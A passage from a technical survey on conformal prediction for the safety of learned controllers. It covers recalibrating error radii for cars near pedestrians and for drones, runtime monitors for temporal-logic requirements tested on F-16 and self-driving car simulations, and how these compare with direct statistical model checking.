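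For runs of 2 time units and a target of 90%, the bound on the model's error is 1.34. To allow for this error, the new controller applies a larger input, at least 1.34 − 0.5x, in the direction that is safe according to the model. This drives the system towards the limit, and every run crosses it in less than a third of the run time. The model's error for a given position and input is unchanged, but it is proportional to the input, and the new controller's inputs are roughly three to four times as large as those in the calibration runs.

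### A radius that allows for the next plan

An earlier paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, first released in November 2025 and later revised, deals with pedestrians who react to the car. Their method updates the car's plan in episodes. At the start of each episode, the planner receives an error bound, the radius r, and chooses all the car's control inputs for the next 50 time steps, so the car doesn't respond to the pedestrian during the run. The planner tries to get the car to end near a goal without wasting effort.

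The car and the pedestrian must stay at least 0.8 apart. The score of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's true and predicted positions. The planner keeps the car at least 0.8 + r from every predicted position, so the run is safe if its score is at most r. The engineers then carry out the plan many times and compute a conformal bound q from the scores.

This q is valid only for the plan that produced it. To extend it to the next plan, they need a sensitivity constant L. If no control input changes by more than d between two plans, the same pedestrian with the same intentions must never end up more than L × d from where they would otherwise have been. The score can then rise by at most L × d, and the next radius has to satisfy

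new r ≥ q + L × (largest change in any control input).

This is a form of adversarially robust conformal prediction, which raises a conformal bound by the most that a limited disturbance could add to the score. The disturbance is usually an attack on the data, but here it is the engineers' change of plan. The new plan depends on the calibration runs, which would normally invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee still holds because the limit on the score's increase applies to every run and every possible new plan.

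The new radius appears on both sides of the requirement, since it determines the new plan. The engineers can search for the smallest radius that works by running the planner for each candidate. They can also use a second constant, which limits how much the plan changes when the radius changes by one unit. The product of the two constants is the gain κ (kappa), and the requirement becomes

new r ≥ q + κ × |new r − old r|.

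If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

new r = (q + κ × old r)/(1 + κ) if q is at most the old radius,

new r = (q − κ × old r)/(1 − κ) if q is larger.

Suppose the gain is 0.5 and the old radius is 2. If the measured bound is 1, the new radius is 1.33, because shrinking the radius by 0.67 could raise the errors by 0.33. If the measured bound is 2.5, the new radius is 3, because enlarging it by 1 could raise the errors by 0.5. With a gain of 1 or more, no radius would satisfy the requirement in the second case, because each additional unit of radius could raise the errors by at least one unit.

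The new plan then has a guarantee before anyone has driven it. With 95% confidence over the calibration runs, it is safe with probability at least 90%. The guarantee requires the engineers to start with a radius they know to be safe and the planner to find a path with the new radius.

The 95% confidence applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates, the chances of error could add up to 100%. With 1,000 runs per episode, an engineer who wants 95% confidence in all 20 updates together would use the 955th smallest score instead of the 939th.

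### How strongly do pedestrians react?

The guarantee depends on the sensitivity constant. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it from how abruptly the car and the pedestrian can respond at each step, but the result grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their simulation, the pedestrian moves away from the car at a speed of 1/(1 + s²), where s is the distance between them. The formula gives a constant of about 190 as long as the two stay at least 0.8 apart. Changing the car's velocity by 0.01, on a scale from −5 to 5, would then add 1.9 to the radius, which is more than twice the method's final radius.

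They therefore suggest estimating the constants from data. The engineers compute plans for a range of radii and observe the pedestrian's path under each. For each pair of radii, they divide the change in the path by the difference in radius, and they use the largest result as the estimate. Under certain conditions, this estimate is an upper bound with a known confidence. The engineers have to subtract its chance of error from the confidence in the final claim.

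This is easy in a simulator, which can repeat a run with the same random numbers and a different plan. On a real street, nobody can repeat an encounter with the same pedestrian in the same frame of mind. Trying a range of radii also means driving plans that don't yet have a guarantee, which the method was meant to avoid. If people decide to cross when the car's speed falls below some value, a small change of plan can have a large effect, and there may be no finite constant.

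### A pedestrian, five drones and a maze

In the pedestrian simulation, the predictor assumes that the pedestrian walks in a straight line and ignores the car. Each episode has 1,000 runs. With the robust update, the radius shrinks from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and safety and the coverage of the tube around the predicted path both meet the 90% target.

When the engineers recalibrate after every episode but ignore the effect of the new plan, tube coverage drops to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovers once the radius stabilizes. Two rules that calibrate only once use a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also falls to nearly zero.

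Coverage probably falls this far because the simulated pedestrians are so alike. After 50 steps, the random part of their movement has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 in each direction. When the car passes closer, nearly all of them step aside by a similar amount and leave the tube together. A real crowd would vary more, so coverage would probably fall less sharply. Low tube coverage doesn't imply collisions, since these pedestrians move away from the car.

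The second experiment simulates a drone flying among five others, where the shared radius is the largest of five separate bounds. The radius starts at 8 metres, the first measured bound is 1.31 metres, and the gain is 0.6. The formula gives (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres for the next episode, and after five updates the radius is about 1.02 metres. The drone makes more progress towards its goal as the radius shrinks.

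No drone collided under any of the rules, including those that ignored the change of plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions in a group where every drone used the same policy, so they barely react to a change in this one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra margin prevents collisions.

They prove that the radius converges if the gain κ is below 1/3, which doesn't cover the drones. An update that enlarges the radius can multiply its distance from the final value by up to 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 3 for a gain of 0.6. But an update that shrinks the radius multiplies this distance by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 for the same gain, apart from sampling error. The drones' radius started at its maximum and shrank, which explains why it still settled. The safety guarantee requires only that the gain is below 1 and isn't underestimated.

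The 2026 paper applies the same update to controllers for systems with unknown dynamics. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is at least zero wherever the system is safe, and the controller allows only inputs that keep it from becoming negative. A control Lyapunov function similarly forces the system towards a target. In both cases, the controller includes a margin for the learned dynamics model's error, and this margin affects which inputs the controller chooses. The engineers don't know the true dynamics, but they have to know how abruptly those dynamics can change.

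One test used a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, a gain of 0.3 and a target coverage of 90%. The model's error stayed within the margin in 66.8% of runs when the engineers calibrated once, in 87.2% when they recalibrated without allowing for the change of controller, and in 99.8% with the robust update. With 200 calibration runs, the cautious formula they also used for the drones should give about 98.5% coverage if the controller didn't affect the errors. The change of controller therefore lowered the second method's coverage by about 11 percentage points, although it ended up only about 3 points below the target. Again, every run was safe under all three methods. In another test, with a pendulum, calibrating once worked well.

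### Testing the final controller

The recalibration rule with no extra margin and the robust update have the same fixed point, a radius equal to the error bound measured when the controller uses that radius. The robust margin matters mainly before the radius reaches that point. Engineers who can tolerate some failures during recalibration, as in a simulator, can skip the margin. They recalibrate until the radius stops changing, freeze the controller, and use new runs to check how often the error exceeds the radius.

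This check needs no sensitivity constant, because the runs come from the controller the engineers intend to use. If the error stays within the radius in all 29 new runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it stays within the radius with probability at least 90%. If the check fails, they need another radius and new runs. If they plan in advance for up to five attempts, they can give each one a fifth of the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion, and each attempt then requires 44 runs without a failure.

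On public roads, the trial runs would put people at risk. The robust update is useful there because it gives a guarantee before the first run, provided the sensitivity constant is right.

### Sorting or reweighting the old data

In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a network that predicts a pedestrian's path from the current positions and the car's planned speeds. Pedestrians can react differently to different plans, but each plan is also a different input to the network. Changing the controller therefore changes how often each input occurs, but not the distribution of the error for a given input.

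They divide the inputs into regions and compute a bound for each. Because a new controller may also change how often each input occurs within a region, they assume that the error distribution changes gradually from one input to the next. The largest possible change within a region is the assumed rate of change times the region's diameter. If this is 5 percentage points and the target is 85%, they use the 90th percentile of the region's errors instead of the 85th. If it is 15 points or more, the method gives no bound for that target.

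The engineers must know the rate of change and have enough data for small regions. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 calibration samples from a simulated pedestrian crossing. When they set the rate to zero, which ignores the shift, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. Raising the rate reduced this to 0.3%. Larger regions led to more collisions, because the many harmless cases at low speed hid the large errors at high speed. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is hardest to meet where a pedestrian abruptly switches from yielding to crossing, which is where a car most needs a reliable bound.

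The 85% target also applies to each time step, not to the whole crossing. The planner chooses among plans partly by their error bounds, so it may favour regions whose bounds are too small by chance. With this much data, the effect is probably minor.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses such selection by estimating a new policy's risk from reweighted data, collected under a policy known to be safe. Suppose that under the safe policy a car at a crossing waits in 90% of cases and goes in 10%, and that 2 of 1,000 recorded cases were near misses, both when the car went. If a new policy would go in 50% of cases, five times as often, each recorded case of going counts five times, and the estimated risk rises from 0.2% to 1%. This estimate accounts for pedestrians' reactions as long as people react to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose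 it.

The method limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe policy. It starts with a strict limit and relaxes it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, would exceed the target δ. The average loss is then at most δ plus a term that depends on how much one calibration example can change the chosen limit. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the target is 10%, and replacing one example changes the limit by 5% on average, the average loss is at most 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%.

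Engineers don't need a sensitivity constant for the pedestrians, but they need to know the probability of every action under both policies. That rules out the planner from the pedestrian simulation unless they add some randomness, because it always chooses the same plan for a given radius, and two different plans have no actions in common to reweight. Long runs are also difficult. If each of 50 successive actions is 10% more likely under the new policy, the whole sequence is 117 times as likely, and a few recorded runs dominate the estimate.

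Prinster and colleagues test their policy control on selecting training data and on designing protein-like sequences, not on vehicles. Their guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for assurance about a particular deployment, but its guarantee is exact only in the limit of unlimited data.

Another option is to assume a limit on how far the distribution of other people's paths can shift, and to enlarge the bound to match. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this approach to plan paths and names the coupling between agents as one possible cause of the shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the engineers have to know the limit on the shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the sensitivity approach to several agents that share the calibration work.

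### Bounds that adapt during the drive

Adaptive conformal prediction requires much less knowledge. It raises the error bound after each error that exceeds the bound and lowers it slightly after each error that doesn't. With a target of 10%, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so the bound tends to settle where about one error in ten exceeds it. This works for any sequence of data, including one that the controller influences, as long as the errors have an upper limit and the car soon learns whether each error exceeded the bound.

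The guarantee covers only the average over many steps. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for any window of W steps. The share of misses is at most δ + (B + g)/(gW), where δ is the target miss rate, B is the largest possible error and g is the step size of the updates. The paper sets g to about a tenth of B, so the second term is about 11/W. With a 10% target, up to 21 of any 100 predictions can miss, and all 21 may come in a row while one pedestrian is crossing. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is 11.1%.

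A composite claim needs the probability that the bound holds throughout one run, which a long-run average doesn't provide. Huang and colleagues state that methods that guarantee only this average lose the guarantee at each time step. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) adds that the average needs a long warm-up period to approach its target. More recent planners such as *CoCoNav* (2026) still limit misses only in the long run.

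Wang and colleagues compared their regional bounds with an adaptive method at the simulated crossing, using 200 runs for each setting.

| Pedestrians | Regional bounds: runs without a collision | Regional bounds: average speed | Adaptive bounds: runs without a collision | Adaptive bounds: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 12.5 m/s | 97.0% | 9.6 m/s |
| 5 | 99.5% | 8.4 m/s | 92.5% | 7.0 m/s |
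| 9 | 100% | 7.4 m/s | 93.5% | 6.4 m/s |

They attribute the difference to the adaptive method's delay. It can't adjust a ten-step prediction until the outcome is known, so its bounds stay fixed for the first ten steps. But when they added slight air resistance to the car's dynamics, neither method had any collisions. The delay was still there, so some of the collisions in the table may come from the optimizer they had to substitute in the adaptive method, which was designed for simpler problems. The regional bounds still allowed higher speeds, but each plan took about 0.1 seconds to compute, three to five times as long as with the adaptive method in the table's settings.

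Long-run coverage doesn't ensure safe driving unless the car also responds to a large bound. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the controller is "eventually safe", meaning that if the bound stays high for long enough, the controller brings the rate of misses below the target, for instance by slowing down. In their highway simulation, the car switches from a fast policy to a cautious one when the predicted danger plus the error bound exceeds a threshold. Runs end after 40 seconds or at the first collision. At speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, runs lasted 38.7 seconds on average with switching and 33.6 seconds with the fast policy alone. When the car could go up to 50 metres per second, faster than in any of the training data, runs averaged 34.9 seconds with switching and 13.3 seconds without it. A policy that received the error bound as an input and learned how to use it lasted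 only 20.1 seconds.

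## Monitoring an aircraft and a self-driving car against temporal logic requirements

Most of the claims so far are made before a run begins. Even if a system is safe in 99% of runs, an operator may be watching one of the unsafe 1%, and the start of the run often gives some warning. A runtime monitor uses the part of the run already observed to predict whether the whole run will meet a requirement. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) build two such monitors in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* and test them in simulations of a fighter aircraft and a self-driving car.

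### Requirements with a margin

Both monitors use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Suppose an aircraft must stay at or above 750 metres during time steps 0 to 4, and must be at 840 metres or higher at some point during steps 2 to 4. With h for the altitude, this is

G[0,4] (h ≥ 750) ∧ F[2,4] (h ≥ 840),

where G means "always", F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and".

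STL also gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it. The condition h ≥ 750 has the value h − 750. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of its two parts, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose the altitudes are 900, 820, 780, 790 and 850 metres. The smallest margin above 750 is 30, so the "always" part has the value 30. During steps 2 to 4, the margins relative to 840 are −60, −50 and 10, so the "eventually" part has the value 10. The robustness is the smaller of the two, 10. The aircraft would still have met the requirement if each altitude had differed by up to 10 metres.

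### Calibrating the verdict or the prediction

Suppose the monitor must give a verdict after step 1, when it has only the values 900 and 820. A neural network predicts 790, 800 and 860 for the remaining steps. The predicted robustness is 20, the smaller of the values for the "always" part (40) and the "eventually" part (20).

The direct method calibrates the predicted robustness. For each calibration run, the engineers stop at the same step, predict the rest of the run, and record the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. In the example, this score is 20 − 10 = 10. A positive score means the predicted robustness was too high. If C is the conformal bound on the score, the actual robustness of a new run is at least the predicted robustness minus C, with probability at least 1 − δ. The monitor declares a run safe if its predicted robustness exceeds C, so it would declare this flight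 safe if C were 15.

The indirect method calibrates the predicted altitudes instead. Suppose the error bounds for the three remaining steps are 15, 20 and 30 metres. The lowest possible altitudes are then 775, 780 and 830 metres. By the same rules, the worst-case value is 25 for the "always" part and −10 for the "eventually" part, so the monitor can't confirm that the flight is safe. But engineers can see that only the return to 840 metres is in doubt, and that the aircraft will stay above 750 metres if the bounds hold.

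This applies the composition rule again, using the rules of the logic instead of the equations of motion. A minimum or maximum never decreases when one of its inputs increases, so the lowest altitudes give the lowest robustness. "Not" would break this argument, but every formula can be rewritten without it, for example by replacing "not below 750" with "at least 750". With probability at least 1 − δ, all the altitudes stay within their bounds, and the actual robustness is then at least the worst-case value.

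### Results for the aircraft and the car

In the first case study, a simulated F-16 starts from random speeds, altitudes and orientations and manoeuvres to avoid hitting the ground. After 2.3 seconds, the monitor must predict whether the altitude will stay at or above 750 metres for another 200 steps, or two seconds. The researchers trained the predictor on 1,520 runs, calibrated on 5,680 and set δ to 5%.

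For the direct method, C is the 5,397th smallest score, which leaves 283 scores above it. For the indirect method, Lindemann and colleagues divide δ among the 200 steps. A finite bound then requires at least 3,999 runs, and even with 5,680 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error in the data. In 100 test flights, neither monitor classified a violating flight as safe, and the direct score stayed within C in 96 flights. The indirect method's robustness estimates were more conservative.

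The second case study uses two learned controllers that steer a car through a long left turn. One requirement is that the car stays within 2.25 metres of the lane's centre after the first 10 seconds. The other is that whenever the car is 1.25 metres or more from the centre, it returns to within 1.25 metres in the next five seconds and then stays there for five seconds. Each controller had 200 calibration runs, which limited the indirect method to a horizon of ten steps, so the researchers tested only the direct method.

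| Requirement | Controller | Score within C (of 100 test runs) | Declared safe but violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Imitation learning | 95 | 1 |
| Stay in lane | Control barrier function | 95 | 0 |
| Recover | Imitation learning | 98 | 1 |
| Recover | Control barrier function | 92 | 2 |

With so few runs, a correct method would give a result as low as 92 about one time in six.

Each controller's predictor worked for both requirements because it predicts the car's movement rather than its robustness. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, instead trained networks to estimate a low and a high quantile of the robustness directly from the current state. For the 5% quantile, the training loss penalizes an outcome below the estimate 19 times as heavily per unit of error as one above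 it. Conformal prediction then adjusts the interval between the two quantiles. If the whole interval is above zero, the monitor predicts that the run will meet the requirement. If it is all below zero, the monitor predicts a violation, and otherwise it returns "uncertain".

The interval can be narrow in calm states and wide in risky ones, while C is the same for every run. Each network works for only one requirement, although Cairoli and colleagues can combine the monitors for two requirements into one for "both" or "either" without retraining. They assume that the future depends only on the current state. They define the problem as achieving the stated coverage from every individual state, which conformal prediction doesn't provide. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) applies this kind of monitor to systems with several distinct possible futures.

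### A budget for differences between calibration and use

These guarantees require the monitored run to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, allow the two distributions to differ by up to a budget ε. One way to measure the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. As with wrong labels, the engineers can then calibrate with δ − ε in place of δ, which means taking the score with rank

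⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

For n = 1,000, δ = 5% and ε = 2%, this is the 971st smallest score instead of the 951st. Once ε reaches δ, no amount of data gives a finite bound.

The method also works with other distances. For each coverage level in calibration, the engineers compute the lowest coverage that any distribution within the budget could produce, then choose a level where this minimum is still 1 − δ. For example, with a budget of 0.05 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a 95% guarantee requires a bound that fails only about 0.8% of the time in calibration conditions. With enough data, this distance always allows a finite bound, but only because a finite budget rules out any event in use that was impossible in calibration.

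In a simple test, the altitudes follow one recorded F-16 flight plus random noise at each step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in use. With δ = 20%, ε = 0.142 and 2,000 calibration runs, the direct method uses the 1,885th smallest score instead of the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached its 80% target only with this adjustment.

Zhao and colleagues estimate ε by collecting runs from both distributions, computing the scores, and smoothing each set of scores into a density curve. They take half the area between the two curves as the estimated distance. But this requires hundreds of runs from actual use, and engineers who have those could calibrate on them directly. The estimate also has no margin for sampling error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate ε only to validate the method, and that in practice it is a tuning parameter.

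The budget also depends on whether the engineers compare whole flights or only the scores. In the F-16 test, the total variation distance between whole flights is about 0.74, because the stronger noise is easy to recognize over 106 readings. A budget that large would rule out any finite bound at δ = 20%. The budget of 0.142 allows a finite bound because it covers only the scores, but a new predictor or requirement changes the scores and requires a new budget.

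Sometimes engineers can calculate the budget. Zhao and colleagues also simulate a robot arm that must show a box to a human inspector and then put it down, moving slowly whenever the box is near the inspector. In calibration, the box starts at a random point in a square with sides of 20 centimetres. In use, the square is one centimetre further along in both directions. The two squares share 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of their area, so the distance between the starting distributions is 0.0975. If nothing else changes, no score can differ by more than this. The researchers' estimates were 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect one. (They left out failed grasps, which could change the exact figure slightly.)

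For the indirect method, they also replace the separate bounds for each step with one scaled score for the whole run, like the time-weighted scores in the Mountain Car comparison. The single score matters more when the bounds must allow for a shift, because dividing δ = 20% among the arm's 13 predicted steps would leave about 1.5% for each, far less than the estimated shift of 7.6%.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of drones. Its logic adds spatial operators such as "somewhere within this distance", whose robustness is the largest value among the drones in reach. In the simulation, one drone must avoid obstacles, reach a goal, and always be able to contact a drone below 50 metres (possibly itself) within six seconds of communication time. The shift comes from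 reducing the swarm's reference speed from 6 to 5.9. The estimated budgets were 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for swarms of five, seven and ten drones.

In one test with five drones, a target of 70% and a budget of 0.217, the direct bound should hold in about 92% of runs at the original speed. When the speed was reduced by less than 2%, the bound held in 87 of 100 runs with one predictor, 78 with another and 69 with a third, so with the third predictor this small change used up roughly the whole budget. The indirect bounds held in every run, but searching for the worst state within each bound took 3.1 seconds per run for five drones and 7.8 seconds for ten, which is slow for a monitor. Calibrating each condition's margin instead of the drones' positions reduced this to less than 0.2 seconds.

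*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reweights the calibration runs instead of setting a budget. Prinster and colleagues had used reweighting to estimate a new policy's risk.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tests a monitor under a much larger shift, and this monitor can override the controller. A learned controller sets an F-16's throttle to hold a given airspeed. The monitor, called a "shield", predicts the airspeed a few steps ahead, adds a conformal bound with δ = 30%, and chooses a throttle setting that keeps the worst-case robustness positive if it can. The hardest test combines a different aerodynamic model, limited throttle, noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed. The aircraft met the requirement in 12 of 20 runs without a shield, 15 with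 a simple shield that only limits throttle changes, and 19 with the conformal shield.

The improvement over having no shield is large, but the result is not the strong probabilistic guarantee that Beirami and Islam describe. They calibrated the bound in normal conditions without allowing for the shift, and the shield's interventions also change the runs. The 19 successes alone show only that the success rate in these conditions is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. If the two shields were equally good, the conformal one would lead by at least this much about 9% of the time.

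### One moment or the whole run

Lindemann and colleagues fixed in advance when the monitor would give its verdict. A monitor that gives a new verdict at every step has many more chances to be wrong.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of calibrating a monitor that takes only images as input and checks requirements about the recent past, such as "the space ahead has been clear for the last four steps". Random-time calibration uses the error at one random moment in each calibration run as the score. The resulting bound holds with 90% probability at a random moment of a new run. Whole-episode calibration uses the largest error in each calibration run, so the bound holds throughout a new run with 90% probability.

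A monitor that is wrong at one step in ten of every run satisfies the random-time guarantee, even though every run contains an error. The stronger guarantee requires much larger margins. The table shows results for a simulated robot crossing paths with three pedestrians, and for recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. "Declared safe" is the share of time steps at which the monitor could confirm the requirement.

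| Requirement over the last 4 steps | Random time: margin | Random time: declared safe | Whole episode: margin | Whole episode: declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing: clear ahead | 0.39 | 96.7% | 5.82 | 49.8% |
| Crossing: clear ahead and to the left | 1.00 | 76.1% | 6.46 | 8.1% |
| Waymo: clear ahead | 0.82 | 96.9% | 6.36 | 64.1% |
| Waymo: clear ahead, left and right | 1.59 | 76.8% | 8.11 | 32.6% |

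All four requirements actually held at 98% or more of the steps. With the stronger guarantee, the monitor therefore outputs "uncertain" at a large share of safe steps, and an operator would soon learn to ignore it.

Hoxha and colleagues also show how one calibration can cover many requirements without a union bound. If none of the network's estimates is too high by more than c, no combination of them by minimum and maximum is too high by more than c either. (The margins in the table are smaller than this would give, because the researchers computed them separately for each requirement.)

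The margin also depends on whether the network estimates the current distances, which the monitor then combines over time, or estimates the combined values directly. For "clear ahead" at the crossing with random-time calibration, estimating current distances gives the smaller margin over one past step, 0.21 compared with 0.33. Over 16 past steps, it gives the larger margin, 2.25 compared with 0.56, because the margin must cover the worst error at any of those steps.

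### What a safe verdict means

Suppose engineers monitor 1,000 flights with δ = 0.05, and 60 of them violate the requirement. A violating flight has a robustness of zero or less. If the direct monitor declares it safe, its predicted robustness was above C, so its score was also above C. Scores exceed C in at most 5% of all flights on average, so the guarantee allows the monitor to declare up to about 50 of the 60 violating flights safe.

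In symbols, the guarantee is

P(declared safe and violating) ≤ δ.

The probability of a violation given a "safe" verdict can be as high as δ divided by the share of flights declared safe, as with CartPole's verified starts. If δ is 5% and the monitor declares 990 of 1,000 flights safe, but 50 of those 990 violate the requirement, the risk after a safe verdict is 5.1%, barely below the 6% risk without a monitor. If it declares only 100 safe, the risk can be 50%. If fewer than 5% of all flights violate the requirement, even a monitor that declares every flight safe satisfies the guarantee.

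Lindemann and colleagues note that the probabilities in their theorem are unconditional, so the 1 − δ guarantee does not apply specifically to the flights that pass. This is easy to misread because the theorem is worded so that the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − δ "if" the predicted robustness exceeds C. In their tests, they also counted a flight as a success whenever the monitor did not clear it, so 98 successes in 100 don't show how reliable a safe verdict is.

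They also suggest searching for the smallest δ at which the monitor would still declare a given run safe. This again means choosing the error rate after seeing the data, so an operator can't take that number as the risk of the individual flight. Of 1,000 flights, up to about 10 that violate the requirement can receive a value of 1% or less. If only 20 flights receive such a value, half of them may be violations.

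Hoxha and colleagues report enough detail to calculate these probabilities for real traffic. The table covers three safety requirements on the Waymo data, using random-time calibration and networks that estimate the combined values. The guarantee applies only to the last column, where it limits the probability to at most 10%.

| Steps that met the requirement | Steps declared safe | Safe verdicts that were wrong | Unsafe steps declared safe | Declared safe and unsafe, share of all steps |
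|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85.0% | 1.5% | 31.9% | 1.3% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

For all three requirements, the monitor stayed well within its guarantee. But for the requirement in the first row, it declared nearly a third of the unsafe steps safe. Even so, 98.5% of its safe verdicts were correct, mainly because unsafe steps were rare.

Engineers who want to limit missed violations can calibrate on violating flights alone. They take the highest predicted robustness among 19 such flights and declare a new flight safe only if its predicted robustness exceeds that value. A new violating flight passes this test with probability at most 5%, so on average the monitor would clear at most 3 of the 60 violating flights instead of 50. If 6% of flights violate the requirement, collecting 19 violating flights takes about 320 flights.

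Engineers can measure how reliable a safe verdict is by freezing the monitor and counting violations only among the new flights it declares safe. As in the earlier counts, if 59 such flights produce no violation, engineers can say with 95% confidence that a flight declared safe has at most a 5% chance of violating the requirement.

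## The same runs used two ways: composed proof versus direct statistical testing

A serious objection to composite claims is that calibration often uses complete runs of the final system, and those runs already show how often the system was safe. Engineers could skip the error bound and the proof and count safety failures directly, such as a car's crashes instead of its monitor's wrong verdicts.

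Geng and colleagues verified a racing car on a corner and claim that it stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls with probability at least 95%. The perception error exceeded its bounds in about 50 of 2,000 separate test runs. They don't report how often the car came closer to a wall than 20.95 centimetres in those runs. If it never did, the exact binomial bound would put the probability of a new run bringing the car too close at no more than 0.15%, at 95% confidence. The same formula applied to the 50 perception violations gives a weaker bound of 3.2%. Counting takes seconds, while the reachable sets took more than 200 hours to compute.

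The direct count has this advantage whatever the numbers are. If the proof is correct and covers all the starting positions, every run in which the errors stay within their bounds is safe, so any unsafe runs are among the 50 that violated the bounds. Fewer failures give a smaller binomial bound, so counting unsafe runs never gives a weaker result than counting violations of the error bounds in the same runs.

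A stricter δ closes only part of the gap. With nine regions and 1,000 calibration runs, the union bound gives finite error bounds only when δ is at least 0.9%, and at 0.9% the verifier has to assume the largest error recorded in each region. The direct count also needs fewer assumptions. On a real track, it would include crashes caused by slipping tyres, which the proof assumes never happen.

### Statistical model checking

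This kind of test is called statistical model checking. Engineers run the whole system many times, usually in simulation, check each run against a requirement such as an STL formula, and infer how often the system violates it. The method suits learned systems because it treats them as black boxes, so a neural network may slow each simulation but doesn't complicate the statistics.

The simplest version fixes the number of runs N in advance and uses the share of violating runs as the estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, this estimate is wrong by more than m with probability at most 2e^(−2Nm²). For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, N has to be at least 18,445. The formula gives the same N whatever the true violation rate is, which is wasteful for safe systems. Engineers who only want to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% need 299 runs without a violation.

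Often a yes or no on whether the system meets its safety target is enough. *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes hypothesis tests as the most popular methods for this. These tests limit both the chance of rejecting a system that meets the target and the chance of accepting one that doesn't. A sequential test checks after every run whether the evidence is strong enough to stop.

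Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable, a rate of 1% is not, and the engineers allow about a 5% chance of error in each direction. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, they keep a running score, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results so far would be at a rate of 1% than at 0.1%. Each failure is ten times as probable at the higher rate, so it adds ln 10, or 2.30. Each safe run is slightly less probable at the higher rate, so it subtracts 0.009. The engineers accept the system when the score falls to −2.94, which is ln(5/95), and reject it when the score reaches +2.94.

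If no run fails, a sequential test can accept the system after 326 runs. One failure raises this to 581 runs, and two failures within the first 185 runs lead to rejection. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs 628. Sequential testing saves the most runs on systems that fail often. At a failure rate of 10%, the test usually ends after about 20 runs. For rates between 0.1% and 1%, it can end in either acceptance or rejection.

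The engineers can't get the same saving by repeating an ordinary binomial test until it succeeds. To show a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, they need 59 runs without a failure or 93 runs with at most one. Suppose they try 59 runs first and, if exactly one fails, continue to 93. A system with a true failure rate of 5% passes the first check with probability 4.8%, but it passes one of the two checks with probability 7.5%, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

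Qin and colleagues list versions of statistical model checking based on sequential tests, Bayesian statistics and Clopper–Pearson bounds. Earlier researchers had used the Clopper–Pearson version on Mountain Car.

### Whole-run tests under a conformal name

Some work that uses the terms "verification" and "conformal prediction" tests the system directly. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, train a network to steer a simulated car past three obstacles to a target. They first plan a path and compute a chain of sets around it. From any state in one set, some control input is certain to bring the car into the next, whatever the disturbance. The network learns to steer towards the middle of the next set, but there is no proof that it always succeeds. Xu and colleagues explain that reachability tools could in principle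 check this but don't scale to tasks with so many time steps.

They therefore score complete runs. The score adds up how far the car strays outside a series of safe boxes, one for each time step, and how far from the target region it ends. A score of zero means the run met the requirement. For each of three starting points, all 1,000 runs scored zero. The conformal rule with δ = 0.1% selects the largest of the 1,000 scores, which is zero, so a new run scores zero with probability at least 99.9%.

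Xu and colleagues call this "formal verification with conformal prediction", but the result comes from counting no failures in 1,000 runs. It doesn't bound the error of any component, and no proof connects an error to the outcome. The 99.9% is an average over possible test sets. For one particular controller, the exact binomial bound is a failure rate of at most 0.30% at 95% confidence. Tightening that bound would take little effort. Each run took at most 0.027 seconds to simulate, so about 133,000 runs would fit in an hour, and if none failed, the bound would be 0.002%.

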